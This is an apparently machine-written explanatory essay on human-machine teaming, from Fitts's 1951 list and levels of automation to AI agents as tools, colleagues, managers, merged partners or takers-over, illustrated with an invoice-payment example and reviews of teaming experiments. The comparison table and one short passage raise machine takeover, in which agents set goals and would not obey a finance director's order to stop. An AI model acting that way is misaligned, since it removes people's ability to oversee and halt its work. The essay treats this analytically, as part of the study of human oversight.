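# Human-machine teaming: from machines as colleagues to merger and machine takeover

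## How work has been divided between people and machines

Human-machine teaming means people and machines sharing work, and is also the name of the research field that studies how to share it. The field grew up in the 1940s around military equipment. Until then, psychologists had mostly tried to select and train people who could cope with the machines. The war pushed them towards changing the machines to suit the people. For decades the machines were autopilots, radar displays and factory robots. Now the machine is often an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machinery, unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers.

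When people and machines share a job, someone or something has to set the goal, do the work, check it and have the power to stop it. Most proposals for the future of work describe one of six arrangements, or ways of dividing these roles. The machine can be a tool that a person uses, a colleague in a team, a worker that people supervise, or a manager that directs people. In the fifth arrangement, a person and a machine might merge so closely that they act and decide as one. The sixth is takeover, in which machines decide what happens and people cannot reverse it.

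### Who is better at what

The oldest proposal still cited for dividing work between people and machines comes from air-traffic control. Ten psychologists wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Fitts (1951), for the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the country's future system. They made eleven comparisons between men and machines to answer what each should do.

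According to this list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a rule), and exercising judgment. The machines of 1951 were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (from a rule to a case, including calculation), and doing many things at once.

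Some entries on Fitts's list rested on measurement. The human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. In another case, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air. Once the pilots could see their instruments, they took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. Fitts and his co-authors admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion. They also warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day be able to do, but later users of the list tended to leave this warning out. The entry on inductive reasoning is now the most outdated. No machine in 1951 could draw general rules from masses of examples, but machine learning consists largely of doing so. By 1962 Fitts himself thought the list trivial and somewhat misleading.

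Critics were already raising a deeper objection in the 1960s. The list compares people and machines function by function, as if they were interchangeable parts. But once engineers can describe a human function exactly enough to make that comparison, they are well on the way to building a machine that performs it. A division of labour based only on who is better at present will therefore keep shifting, mostly towards machines.

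The 1951 work's discussion of four possible futures for air-traffic control has lasted better than its list. The four were full automation; automation with a human monitor; machines doing most of the work while people perform certain critical functions; and people in charge, with better computers and displays to help them. The group was most sceptical of the human monitor. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Someone who must take over in an emergency has to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it, which an inattentive monitor will not. A pilot who relies on the autopilot may also lose the skill of flying by hand that an emergency requires.

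Fitts and his colleagues proposed reversing the usual arrangement so that machines would monitor people. For example, a device might prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The chairman of the committee that issued the work warned in his foreword that readers might dispute this, and the group listed the weakness of human monitors as a hypothesis that still needed testing in power plants and military lookout posts. How well people monitor machines still matters, because many companies that use AI agents today give people roughly that job.

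### Thinking with a computer

Nine years later, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider approached the problem by examining his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957, he had tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but he saw the relations as soon as the graphs were done. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He needed several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable, then only a few seconds to read off the answer.

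Licklider observed only himself, and he said he hoped he was not typical. His log also measures hours, not value, and the few seconds of insight may have been worth more than the afternoon of arithmetic. The log is persuasive because he also admitted, with embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. A computer that took over the plotting would therefore save him time and also change which problems he could attempt.

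Licklider modeled the partnership between people and machines on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree's fruit. This is a strong form of interdependence, in which the result one member gets depends on what the other does. Licklider thought no existing system had it. In some systems, the machine only extended a person's arm or eye. In others, engineers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so people helped the machine by filling the gaps.

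J. C. R. Licklider wanted computers to help people while they were still working out what the problem was. The computers of his day could only solve problems that somebody had fully formulated in advance. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle that way. The commander would formulate the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, after the battle was over, receive a 20-foot sheet of paper suggesting a tactic worth simulating.

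In the partnership Licklider foresaw, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and deal with very improbable events. The computer would test the hypotheses against data, run simulations, draw the graphs and do the routine work between decisions. This looks much like Fitts's division, but Licklider expected the contributions to blend in many operations until nobody could separate them neatly. He also thought the arrangement would be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. One Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this would give the partnership some 15 years of use, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.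 Much of the present disagreement is about whether that period has ended, and for which kinds of work.

### Levels and stages of automation

Fitts's list sorts whole functions into two piles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were working on something that fitted neither pile, namely underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that a person on the surface steers with help from a computer. They described a ladder of ten levels between no automation and full automation. Later writers usually give it in a condensed form:

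1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
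9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The important step is from level 5 to level 6. Up to level 5, the machine acts only after a person approves. At level 6 it acts unless a person objects, so even an absent supervisor's silence counts as approval. From there on the machine has some degree of delegation, meaning that a person has given it a goal and the authority to choose the steps towards it. Oversight, which is a person's ability to see what a machine does, judge it, correct it and stop it, also declines as the levels rise. At level 7 the person still sees everything, but only after the fact, and by level 9 the machine controls what the person sees.

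Critics complained that the ladder didn't help designers choose a level. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to. They wanted to counter the popular belief that a system was either automated or not.

A more serious weakness is that one number has to describe a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) dealt with this by splitting the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree.

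Software that helps a company pay its suppliers might collect every invoice from the company's mailbox and read it without human help, so automation of the gathering is high. It compares each invoice with the original order and the delivery record, so automation of the analysis is high too. It then recommends paying or holding the invoice and waits, which puts automation of the decision at level 4. Automation of the action is at level 1, because a clerk logs in to the bank and types the transfer. A rival product might leave clerks to read the invoices and make the decisions, but send the payments itself. A salesperson could call both products "automated invoice processing", though they fail at different stages. If the first product misreads a figure, a clerk has a chance to notice before any money moves.

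That chance may be smaller than it looks. The clerk decides from what the software has gathered and analysed, and if the software leaves out a delivery record, the clerk may never learn that there was one. A person can formally make the whole decision and still know only what the machine presents about the case. Parasuraman and colleagues made the related point that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

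### Scales for machines that take on roles

The ten levels suit a machine that helps with one decision at a time. An AI agent may make hundreds of small decisions in an afternoon, so newer scales describe the role the machine or person plays.

Thomas Malone, a management scholar at MIT, describes four roles for machines in *Superminds* (2018). A tool does what its user directs, moment by moment. An assistant can work without constant attention and take some initiative towards its user's goals. A peer does the same sort of work as the people around it. A manager assigns tasks to people, directs them or evaluates what they do. Traffic lights have filled the manager role for about a century by directing drivers, a job that police officers used to do.

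In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead define levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, passing tasks back and forth. With the user as consultant, the agent takes the lead and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. With the user as approver, the agent makes contact only when it needs a decision, such as whether to take a risky step. An observer watches and can hit an emergency switch. They mainly argue that a designer chooses an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. The designer could give a very capable agent an operator or, unwisely, leave a weak one with only an observer.

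The Human Agency Scale of Shao and colleagues (2025), from *Future of Work with AI Agents*, describes tasks. Its five steps run from H1 to H5, and the human share grows with the number:

- **H1:** the agent does the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs human input at a few key points.
- **H3:** person and agent work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the agent needs substantial human input to complete the task.
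- **H5:** the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The researchers built the scale to ask workers about their own jobs, and they do not treat a high number as better than a low one. The middle step, H3, needs some care because it combines a description of a way of working with a claim that it improves results. A clerk and an agent could share a task equally and still do it worse than the agent would alone, and the scale has no obvious place for that case.

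### One task under six arrangements

Of these scales, only Malone's includes a machine that directs people, and none includes merger or takeover. Comparing all six arrangements requires a simpler method, which is to hold one task fixed and ask the same questions about each arrangement.

The task is paying supplier invoices at a medium-sized company. Somebody has to check each invoice against the order and the delivery, decide whether to pay, hold or dispute it, and send the money. A finance director is responsible for the result, and at least one clerk works on the task in most arrangements.

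| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who does the work | Who checks it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The finance director | The clerk, using software to read and add up invoices | The clerk | The clerk, at any step |
| Colleague | The finance director, for clerk and agent together | The agent matches invoices to orders; the clerk settles disputes with suppliers | Clerk and agent check each other's part | The clerk or the director; the agent can hold a payment and ask |
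| Supervised worker | The finance director | Several agents, from mailbox to bank | A human supervisor, who looks at samples and at the cases the agents flag | The supervisor, if they notice before the money leaves |
| Manager | The directors set the overall aim; the machine turns it into daily targets | Clerks, on the invoices that the machine assigns | The machine, which scores the clerks | The directors; a clerk can only object or refuse |
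| Merger | The joined person and machine, within the company's aims | The joined person and machine | An outside auditor, since no separate checker remains inside the pair | The company, by closing the account; the person, if they can still disconnect |
| Takeover | Machines | Machines, or people on the machines' terms | Machines | No person |

The five user roles of Feng and colleagues all fall within the first three rows. The operator uses the agent as a tool, the collaborator works with it as a colleague, and the consultant, approver and observer supervise it, each doing less than the one before. A company can be in several rows at once. It might treat its agent as a supervised worker for small, regular bills and as a tool for anything above a certain sum.

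A visitor to an office would have trouble telling machines working under supervision from a machine takeover. In both cases, machines process the invoices and pay the suppliers without anyone touching a keyboard. The difference is who sets the goal and who can stop the work, and neither is visible on an ordinary day. It would show in whether the agents obeyed when the finance director told them to stop paying a particular supplier.

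## The machine as a tool

Defenders of the tool arrangement want to keep it however capable machines become. They accept that a machine may read, plan or calculate better than its user, but they still want engineers to build machines for people to operate, companies to describe them as equipment, and the law to hold makers and users accountable for what the machines do.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces this view to Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who demonstrated the computer mouse to the public in 1968. Licklider had wanted to think with a computer much as one thinks with a colleague, whereas Engelbart, in his 1962 plan *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated the computer as one part of a system that also included the person's language, working methods and training. He wanted to improve these parts together. His aim was what researchers now call augmentation, in which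 a person with a machine does better than the person alone.

### Control and automation on separate axes

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels form a single scale, on which more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued that this scale had misled designers into thinking they must trade one for the other. He admitted that he had repeated the idea in his own textbook. He proposed separate axes for automation and human control, and said that designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

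A phone camera shows how a tool can automate a great deal and still leave the user in control. It sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts for poor light. The user sees the picture before taking it, chooses the moment and can edit the result. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can refocus by touching the person on the screen. A fully manual camera takes more work and arguably gives the user less control over how the picture turns out.

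Shneiderman's more serious example is the pump that gives pain relief to patients after surgery. He described four designs:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lock blocks another dose for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours. | The patient squeezes a trigger. Sensors and machine learning set the dose and prevent an overdose, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps. |
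| Low human control | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. |

The pump that chooses doses by itself is flawed because its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The trigger lets the patient give the machine this information, which it has no other way to get.

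Even in the top right design, the patient controls only when to ask. The machine sets how much to give, and the hospital can see what happened. Control and automation can both be high because they cover different parts of the job. The framework's greatest weakness is that Shneiderman offered no way to measure either axis. He listed objective measures as work still to be done. Without them, a manufacturer can claim high human control even if the user can only press a button.

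Shneiderman did not want every device to combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. He also thought designers could automate too much or give people too much control. He blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on excessive automation. The aircraft had an automatic flight-control system that relied on a single sensor. Its designers, he said, believed the system could not fail, so the manual left it out and nobody trained the pilots to override it.

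Too much human control can also kill people. A lock on jet engines stops the pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Fitts and his colleagues had proposed a similar safeguard for air-traffic controllers. A tool in Shneiderman's sense can therefore block its user, and its makers share control through the limits they build in. He wanted those makers to keep records like those of an aircraft's flight recorder, and regulators, auditors and insurers to provide independent oversight.

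### The people behind the product

Shneiderman wrote that "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". His main point was that designers who picture the computer as a teammate build worse products. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Evans, Robbins and Bryson objected to the word "collaboration" on philosophical and political grounds.

They argued that collaborators have similar status, or at least behave as if they did. Each can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom over the means it uses, but at least one person always chooses its ends. They called this relationship heteronomy, which means being governed by someone else's purposes. The invoice agent might work out how to match orders with deliveries, but the finance director would still set the aim of paying suppliers on time.

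The person who decided what the machine is for may not be the person working beside it, and their interests may differ. Evans and colleagues expected that most people's AI "co-workers" would belong to their employers, and they described workplace AI as mainly an extension of capital rather than labour. Suppose the invoice agent also records how long each clerk takes to settle a dispute. A clerk who thinks of it as a colleague may ask it for help with a muddle she would never mention in front of the director. She might be more careful if everyone called it the company's software.

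Human employees collaborate even though they also work towards ends that somebody else chose. The clerk did not decide when the company should pay its suppliers, but she has other ends of her own, can refuse an order or resign, and can answer for her conduct in court. None of this is true of the invoice agent in the same sense. If machines one day acquired ends of their own, the claim about status would weaken, but the claim about ownership would still hold for as long as companies owned the machines.

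The words used for a machine may also affect how well people check its work. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes an experiment in which people caught fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee".

### Tools that extend the worker

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson arrived at a similar design by asking what makes a worker's skill valuable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, compared three imaginary products for aircraft maintenance:

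- **The Automator** watches through cameras and sensors on a hard hat and tells an untrained person what to do.
- **The Assistant** takes a trained mechanic's photographs, data and notes, recommends tests and repairs, and completes the paperwork.
- **Liftoff** teaches the mechanic to maintain spacecraft, a job that hardly anyone does yet, and then helps on the job.

An airline might buy the Automator, the Assistant or Liftoff to keep its costs down or its staff busy, but they affect the mechanic very differently. The Automator makes years of training nearly worthless. With the Assistant, the mechanic keeps the job and can take on harder faults. Liftoff opens up a new trade. People who hold the tool view hope that machines will let workers keep their tasks and do more.

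Acemoglu and colleagues also argued that a machine working alone has to be almost flawless, since nobody would accept a spreadsheet that produced false figures. A machine that helps an expert, as a stethoscope helps a doctor, can be useful even if it is much less reliable. Modern AI does not follow fixed rules, so they thought it less trustworthy on its own than ordinary software, and more valuable alongside a person who exercises judgment.

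The stethoscope comparison is limited because a stethoscope delivers sounds for the doctor to interpret, while an AI system may deliver the diagnosis itself. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis could do worse than one with no help, so a fallible tool needs a user who is able and willing to check it. The argument also depends on how reliable machines are now. Like Fitts's list, it will weaken for any task that machines learn to do almost without error.

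One product of this kind is the Electrician's Assistant from Schneider Electric. A worker enters pictures of faulty equipment, and a language model draws on records of past problems to suggest what to try next. Engineers can correct its recommendations. Acemoglu and colleagues cited a report that the tool had halved the average time engineers spent on maintenance reports, but had no data on how it affected wages.

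The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubted that anyone could tell in advance which tools would help workers. A tool that spreads a skill makes it less scarce, so people who already have it may earn less. Gans pointed out that schools do the same and that nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues had conceded part of this, acknowledging that their imaginary Assistant might expose experienced mechanics to competition from novices. They still thought companies' incentives and the AI field's ambition to build machines that exceed all human abilities were pushing developers too far towards Automators. In O'Donnell's article, Acemoglu called the marketing of agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition".

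The three economists call AI a "collaborator" throughout, which conflicts with Evans, Robbins and Bryson's position. But the economists explain the idea using a stethoscope and a builder's laser level as examples. They disagree with the philosophers more about the name than the design.

### When nobody is operating it

The main objection to treating an autonomous agent as a tool is that it is hard to say anyone operated it. A camera's user sees the picture before pressing the button. A finance director, by contrast, might give an agent the month's invoices at six in the evening and go home. By morning, the agent could have read the mailbox, written to several suppliers, settled some disputes and paid 300 bills.

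The problem is mainly that an agent chooses its steps as it goes, including some that neither its maker nor the director foresaw. The number of hours it runs matters less. Shneiderman counted thermostats and dishwashers among his well-controlled machines, although both run unattended, and O'Donnell likewise describes agents as AI tools that work in a loop until they achieve a goal. But a dishwasher's maker fixed the steps of the cycle in advance, and its owner knows roughly what they are. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that programming with an agent starts to resemble collaboration once the agent gathers the background to a problem, edits several files, updates the tests and proposes the finished change.

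Some agents act without waiting for a request. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that worked in the chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people privately without being asked. It had no single user, and one participant compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. The researchers concluded that "tool" was the wrong word for a machine that shared initiative and judgment with the people around it. They were also wary of "teammate", because it obscures who is accountable for mistakes.

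Their evidence comes from interviews with 17 people at one company. The agent's developers were among the co-authors, though a separate group of researchers ran and analysed the interviews. More importantly, the developers had told the agent to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it like a teammate. Unsurprisingly, it didn't feel like a tool, and Shneiderman could fairly answer that the developers should have built something else.

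Joanna Bryson, one of the three who objected to the word "collaboration", has a reply that applies to any agent, however it behaves. *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (Bryson, 2026) defines responsibility as something that the moral agents in a society assign to one another to uphold that society. On this definition, a machine does not become responsible just by running unattended, because it is still a company's product. Bryson said that people now often use AI to blur accountability, but that they don't have to. She saw the EU's AI regulation as a way to enforce product liability, including for software that acts autonomously. By this reasoning, the company must answer for what its agent paid overnight, and perhaps the agent's maker must too, much as if an unattended boiler had flooded the building.

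The reply establishes that people are responsible, but not which people. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. Some had to explain an AI system's consequential decisions to the people affected. Calling the system a tool could make this worse, since people usually blame a bad cut on the carpenter, not the saw's maker. A software engineer in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) was comfortable being accountable as long as the system only made suggestions, because an accountable person has to be able to "stand behind the decision". A clerk who arrives to find that an AI system has already made 300 payments is in a much worse position to do that.

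A person can also have formal authority over a machine but no time to use it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts. Shneiderman noted that market managers with good logs can often repair the damage from such crashes. Control after the event depends on being able to undo what the machine did, as when an exchange cancels a trade. A company that has paid a fraudster may never recover the money.

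To keep the overnight agent a tool, a designer could give it a lock like the one on the pain pump. The agent might read, match and plan all night, and pay small bills to familiar suppliers up to a fixed total. It would hold large payments and any payment to a new bank account until a clerk had looked at them. The clerk would then face a queue every morning, and the company would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for.

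## The machine as a colleague

A machine colleague, or machine teammate, is a machine with a role in a team whose members depend on one another's work. A clerk who arrives to a queue of held payments needs to know why the agent held each one, what it has tried and whether it got stuck. A lock on payments doesn't provide this information. People who want machines to be colleagues think designers should build machines that do, because a machine that does part of a job has to coordinate with whoever does the rest.

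Automation can do its own task well and still leave its human colleagues less prepared to do theirs, as an example from aviation shows. When ice makes one wing lift less than the other, the automatic controls can compensate, and the pilots may notice nothing until the controls are close to the limit of what they can correct. The pilots then have to take over late and unprepared. A human co-pilot who had to push harder and harder on the controls would probably mention it. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that this kind of problem had played a part in several aviation accidents and incidents.

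A second argument concerns how engineers divide work between people and machines. They usually give each task to whichever does it better, as Fitts's list encourages. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) objects that this leaves out coordination, which is the hard part of working together. The better choice for a task may also change from hour to hour. Software can reassign tasks, but somebody must then decide what to reassign and when, and each change affects everyone else's work.

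### What teamwork demands

Klein and colleagues started from how people work together. They thought that people in a team enter into a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Anyone who intends to drop out has to signal it. Drivers have such a compact about the rules of the road, and someone rushing a passenger to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to rely on those rules being followed.

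Teams also need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions their members share. Maintaining it takes effort, even when everyone has the same information in front of them. At an Army exercise the group watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he telephoned to check.

From this they derived ten challenges for an automated team member. The invoice agent can illustrate most of them:

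1. It must accept the team's goals and its own role, and warn the others if it can no longer do its part. An agent that loses access to the mailbox at midnight should alert somebody instead of just stopping.
2. It must keep track of what the others are trying to do and whether they are in difficulty. If the clerk has 40 disputes waiting, the agent should recognise that she is swamped before it sends her ten more.
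3. People must be able to predict it, and it must be able to predict them. This can conflict with adaptability. If the agent keeps adjusting to the clerk's habits, she may be less sure what it will do next.
4. People must be able to direct it. The finance director should be able to lower the limit on automatic payments one evening and have the change apply that night, without calling a programmer.
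5. It must make its state and intentions obvious. Flight-management computers often left airline pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next.
6. It must interpret other people's signals, including pauses and changes of pace. A clerk who suddenly rejects every match within a second has either spotted something wrong or stopped reading.
7. It must be able to negotiate goals. If the company runs short of cash, an agent with instructions to pay every bill on time should raise the conflict.
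8. It must treat planning as joint and tentative. Klein and colleagues pointed to software for mixed teams of people and robots that tracks the whole plan, looks for steps that are likely to fail and reassigns the work.
9. It must help to direct attention without flooding people with messages. Alarms with fixed thresholds do this badly, because they tend to go off too early or too late.
10. It must help to keep down the cost of coordinating. An agent that asks about every invoice may take more of the clerk's time than it saves.

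In 2004 the group thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into such a compact. At best, they expected future agents to be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be. Language models have since made some of the ten challenges much easier. An agent can now write a status report in plain English and make sense of an irritated reply. Goal negotiation looks harder than it did, because one agent may serve many people. The workplace agent that Qadri and colleagues studied would have had to weigh a whole team's priorities.

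A list of ten is also a lot for an engineer to design for. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named just two basic requirements, observability and directability. Users need to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a reason to intervene. Johnson and colleagues added predictability and built a design method around all three.

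Their example of a blind person with a guide dog shows how the needs arise. The person can't see, so they rely on the dog to steer, and this creates a new need to control where the dog goes. Spoken commands make the dog directable. The harness makes it observable, since its handle lets the person feel the dog slow down or turn. Training makes it predictable, so the person can count on it to stop at a kerb. Without these, even a dog with excellent eyesight would be a dangerous guide.

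Johnson and colleagues also separated "hard" dependencies, without which the joint work can't happen, from "soft" ones, which offer a chance to do it better. The blind person's need for guidance is a hard dependency. An agent that processes invoices might have a soft dependency on a clerk who remembers that a certain supplier often bills twice. The agent could do the work without this information, but a design that lets her easily pass it on will catch more mistakes. Designers who ask only what the machine can't do alone would overlook this option.

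The group illustrated the method with its results from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest in which 26 teams from eight countries used simulated robots for disaster work. A contest shows that a design can work under pressure, but not how much of the result came from the method, because the teams also differed in skill, software and money.

### An agenda from 819 questions

By 2018, collaboration researchers could imagine machines that did much more than follow a plan. Early that year, Seeber, Bittner and colleagues surveyed 65 of these researchers for *Machines as teammates* to find out what the field would need to study. Eight were co-authors of the paper, 42 were invited experts and 15 came through a conference mailing list.

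The survey opens with a story about a hurricane in Florida. A technician wants to send a repair robot to a cracking bridge. Kate, an AI weather expert, disagrees, because a clinic with 30 critical patients has lost power and the storm surge will reach it in 20 minutes. Their boss finds a way to handle both. The tool view has trouble accounting for Kate's disagreement, because a tool would have sent the robot to the bridge.

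The researchers then listed every question they thought the field would have to answer. Free brainstorming produced 270 questions, and prompts on topics such as ethics, economics and politics produced another 549, for a total of 819. The 12 co-authors merged duplicates and sorted the rest into themes. They ended up with three areas of design: the machine, the collaboration (the team, its tasks and its working practices) and the institutions around it, including liability and training.

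While sorting the questions, they noticed that many came in opposed pairs. One person had asked how much people would enjoy working with a machine, and another had asked how to deal with people's anger at it. They called these pairs dualities and identified 17. A machine might add to a team's knowledge or cause its members' knowledge to decline. It might improve decisions so consistently that people lose the ability to criticise them, or speed up the work until people can't keep up.

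All 17 are expectations rather than findings, and they come from specialists who had just read a story in which the machine was competent and the humans listened to it. The co-authors also chose which concepts to keep, partly based on whether earlier researchers had found ways to measure them. But they were right to expect effects in both directions, and they cited an early case. Expert polygraph examiners who worked with an AI system became no better at detecting lies, because they felt it threatened their expertise and disregarded its correct advice.

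### What counts as a team

An agenda is only useful if its results add up, and studies of "human-AI teams" turn out to describe very different things. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 53 papers containing 54 experiments. They classified each team by how its members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led and how they communicated. Five combinations covered 42 of the experiments:

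| Cluster | Experiments | Members | How they work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | The AI recommends, then the person decides | Identifying dog breeds in pictures |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Each has a different role; they work as a unit and share the lead | A drone crew photographing targets |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Different roles, with repeated exchanges and one member in charge | A cooking game in which each handles different steps |
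| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Both do the same job and share the lead | Passing the ball in a car-football video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All do the same job and share the lead | Agreeing on answers in a quiz |

An "ad hoc" team forms for one job and then disbands. Hughes and Habli use "equanimity" to mean that members have equal, interchangeable roles.

The differences affect which lessons carry over. Suppose an experiment with the football game finds a good way for two players to share the lead. The finding would be little help to someone designing an assistant that identifies dogs, because the person using it always makes the final decision. Researchers who study assistants often ask when people accept or reject a recommendation. But a player in the cooking game has much less freedom to reject her machine partner, since she may need it to chop the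 onions before she can fry them.

Larger teams differ in the same way. People on a quiz team can still answer the questions if their AI breaks down, but if the AI navigator on a drone crew breaks down, the rest of the crew may not know the route. A finding about how well quiz teams cope with a failed machine therefore might not apply to drone crews. Even two experiments that used the most common line-up, one person and one AI, may have little else in common.

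Hughes and Habli also checked the experiments against the field's definition, which requires distinct, complementary abilities and an AI that acts as a team member. They judged that a strict reading would exclude all 18 assistants, because they are only tools, and all seven equanimity teams, because their members have the same role. Together these make up 25 of the 54 experiments, or 46 per cent. The AI advised others in 32 of the experiments and managed others in only two. Much of the evidence on machine colleagues therefore concerns the kind of tool Shneiderman describes.

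One of the two researchers sorted the experiments into clusters alone, so another reader might sort some of them differently. They also searched only for the phrase "human-AI team", which misses work on "human-autonomy teaming", a common name for similar research. Neither weakness gives much reason to think that all these teams are alike. They propose that researchers use a checklist to report, among other things, who leads, who depends on whom and whether members can swap roles.

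### Machine teammates in experiments

A drone crew makes a good test of teamwork because no member can do the job alone. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulator in which crews of three fly 40-minute missions to photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot controls height and speed, and negotiates both with the photographer. The photographer tells the others whether the picture is good. The crew has to exchange this information in the right order and on time.

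Long before today's language models, the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a program to act as the pilot in a crew. It was written within ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking, and had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It exchanged typed messages with its crewmates, including messages with spelling mistakes. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it averaged 889 points, compared with 767 for human pilots in the crew experiment. Cooke and colleagues nevertheless predicted that it would do better on its own than in a team. They expected it to mistime its requests and interruptions and to be poor at backing up its crewmates.

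*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared crews that had the synthetic pilot, an ordinary human pilot or an expert human pilot. Crews with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as ordinary human crews, but they handled individual targets less efficiently. Crews with an expert did best, and much of the expert's advantage came from passing on and asking for information at the right time.

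The human crewmates may have contributed to the problem by communicating less with the machine. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which all three crew members were human, but some crews were told that the third was a synthetic agent. In preliminary observations, the other two members of those crews tended to ignore that person and send terser messages.

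*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods firm, in which professionals worked on product ideas for their own businesses. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it.

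The AI therefore supplied some of what a human colleague brings, including knowledge from another department. But it was a chatbot that answered typed questions, so in Hughes and Habli's terms it was closer to an assistant than to a member of a drone crew. The word "teammate" in the title describes the role it replaced more accurately than the way it worked.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) gave the machine more of a colleague's powers. In October 2024 they randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent, and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners chatted and edited in a shared workspace. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could write and edit text and choose or generate pictures. Every ten seconds the system prompted it to decide whether to act. Only a person could submit a finished ad, and participants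 learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI.

The participants made 11,024 ads. People with an AI partner submitted 50 per cent more each than people with a human partner. A separate group of 1,168 raters scored the ads on a seven-point scale and gave those made with AI about 0.32 points more for text and 0.14 points less for images. The AI-assisted ads were also more alike in their wording, which could matter to a company that wants variety more than competence.

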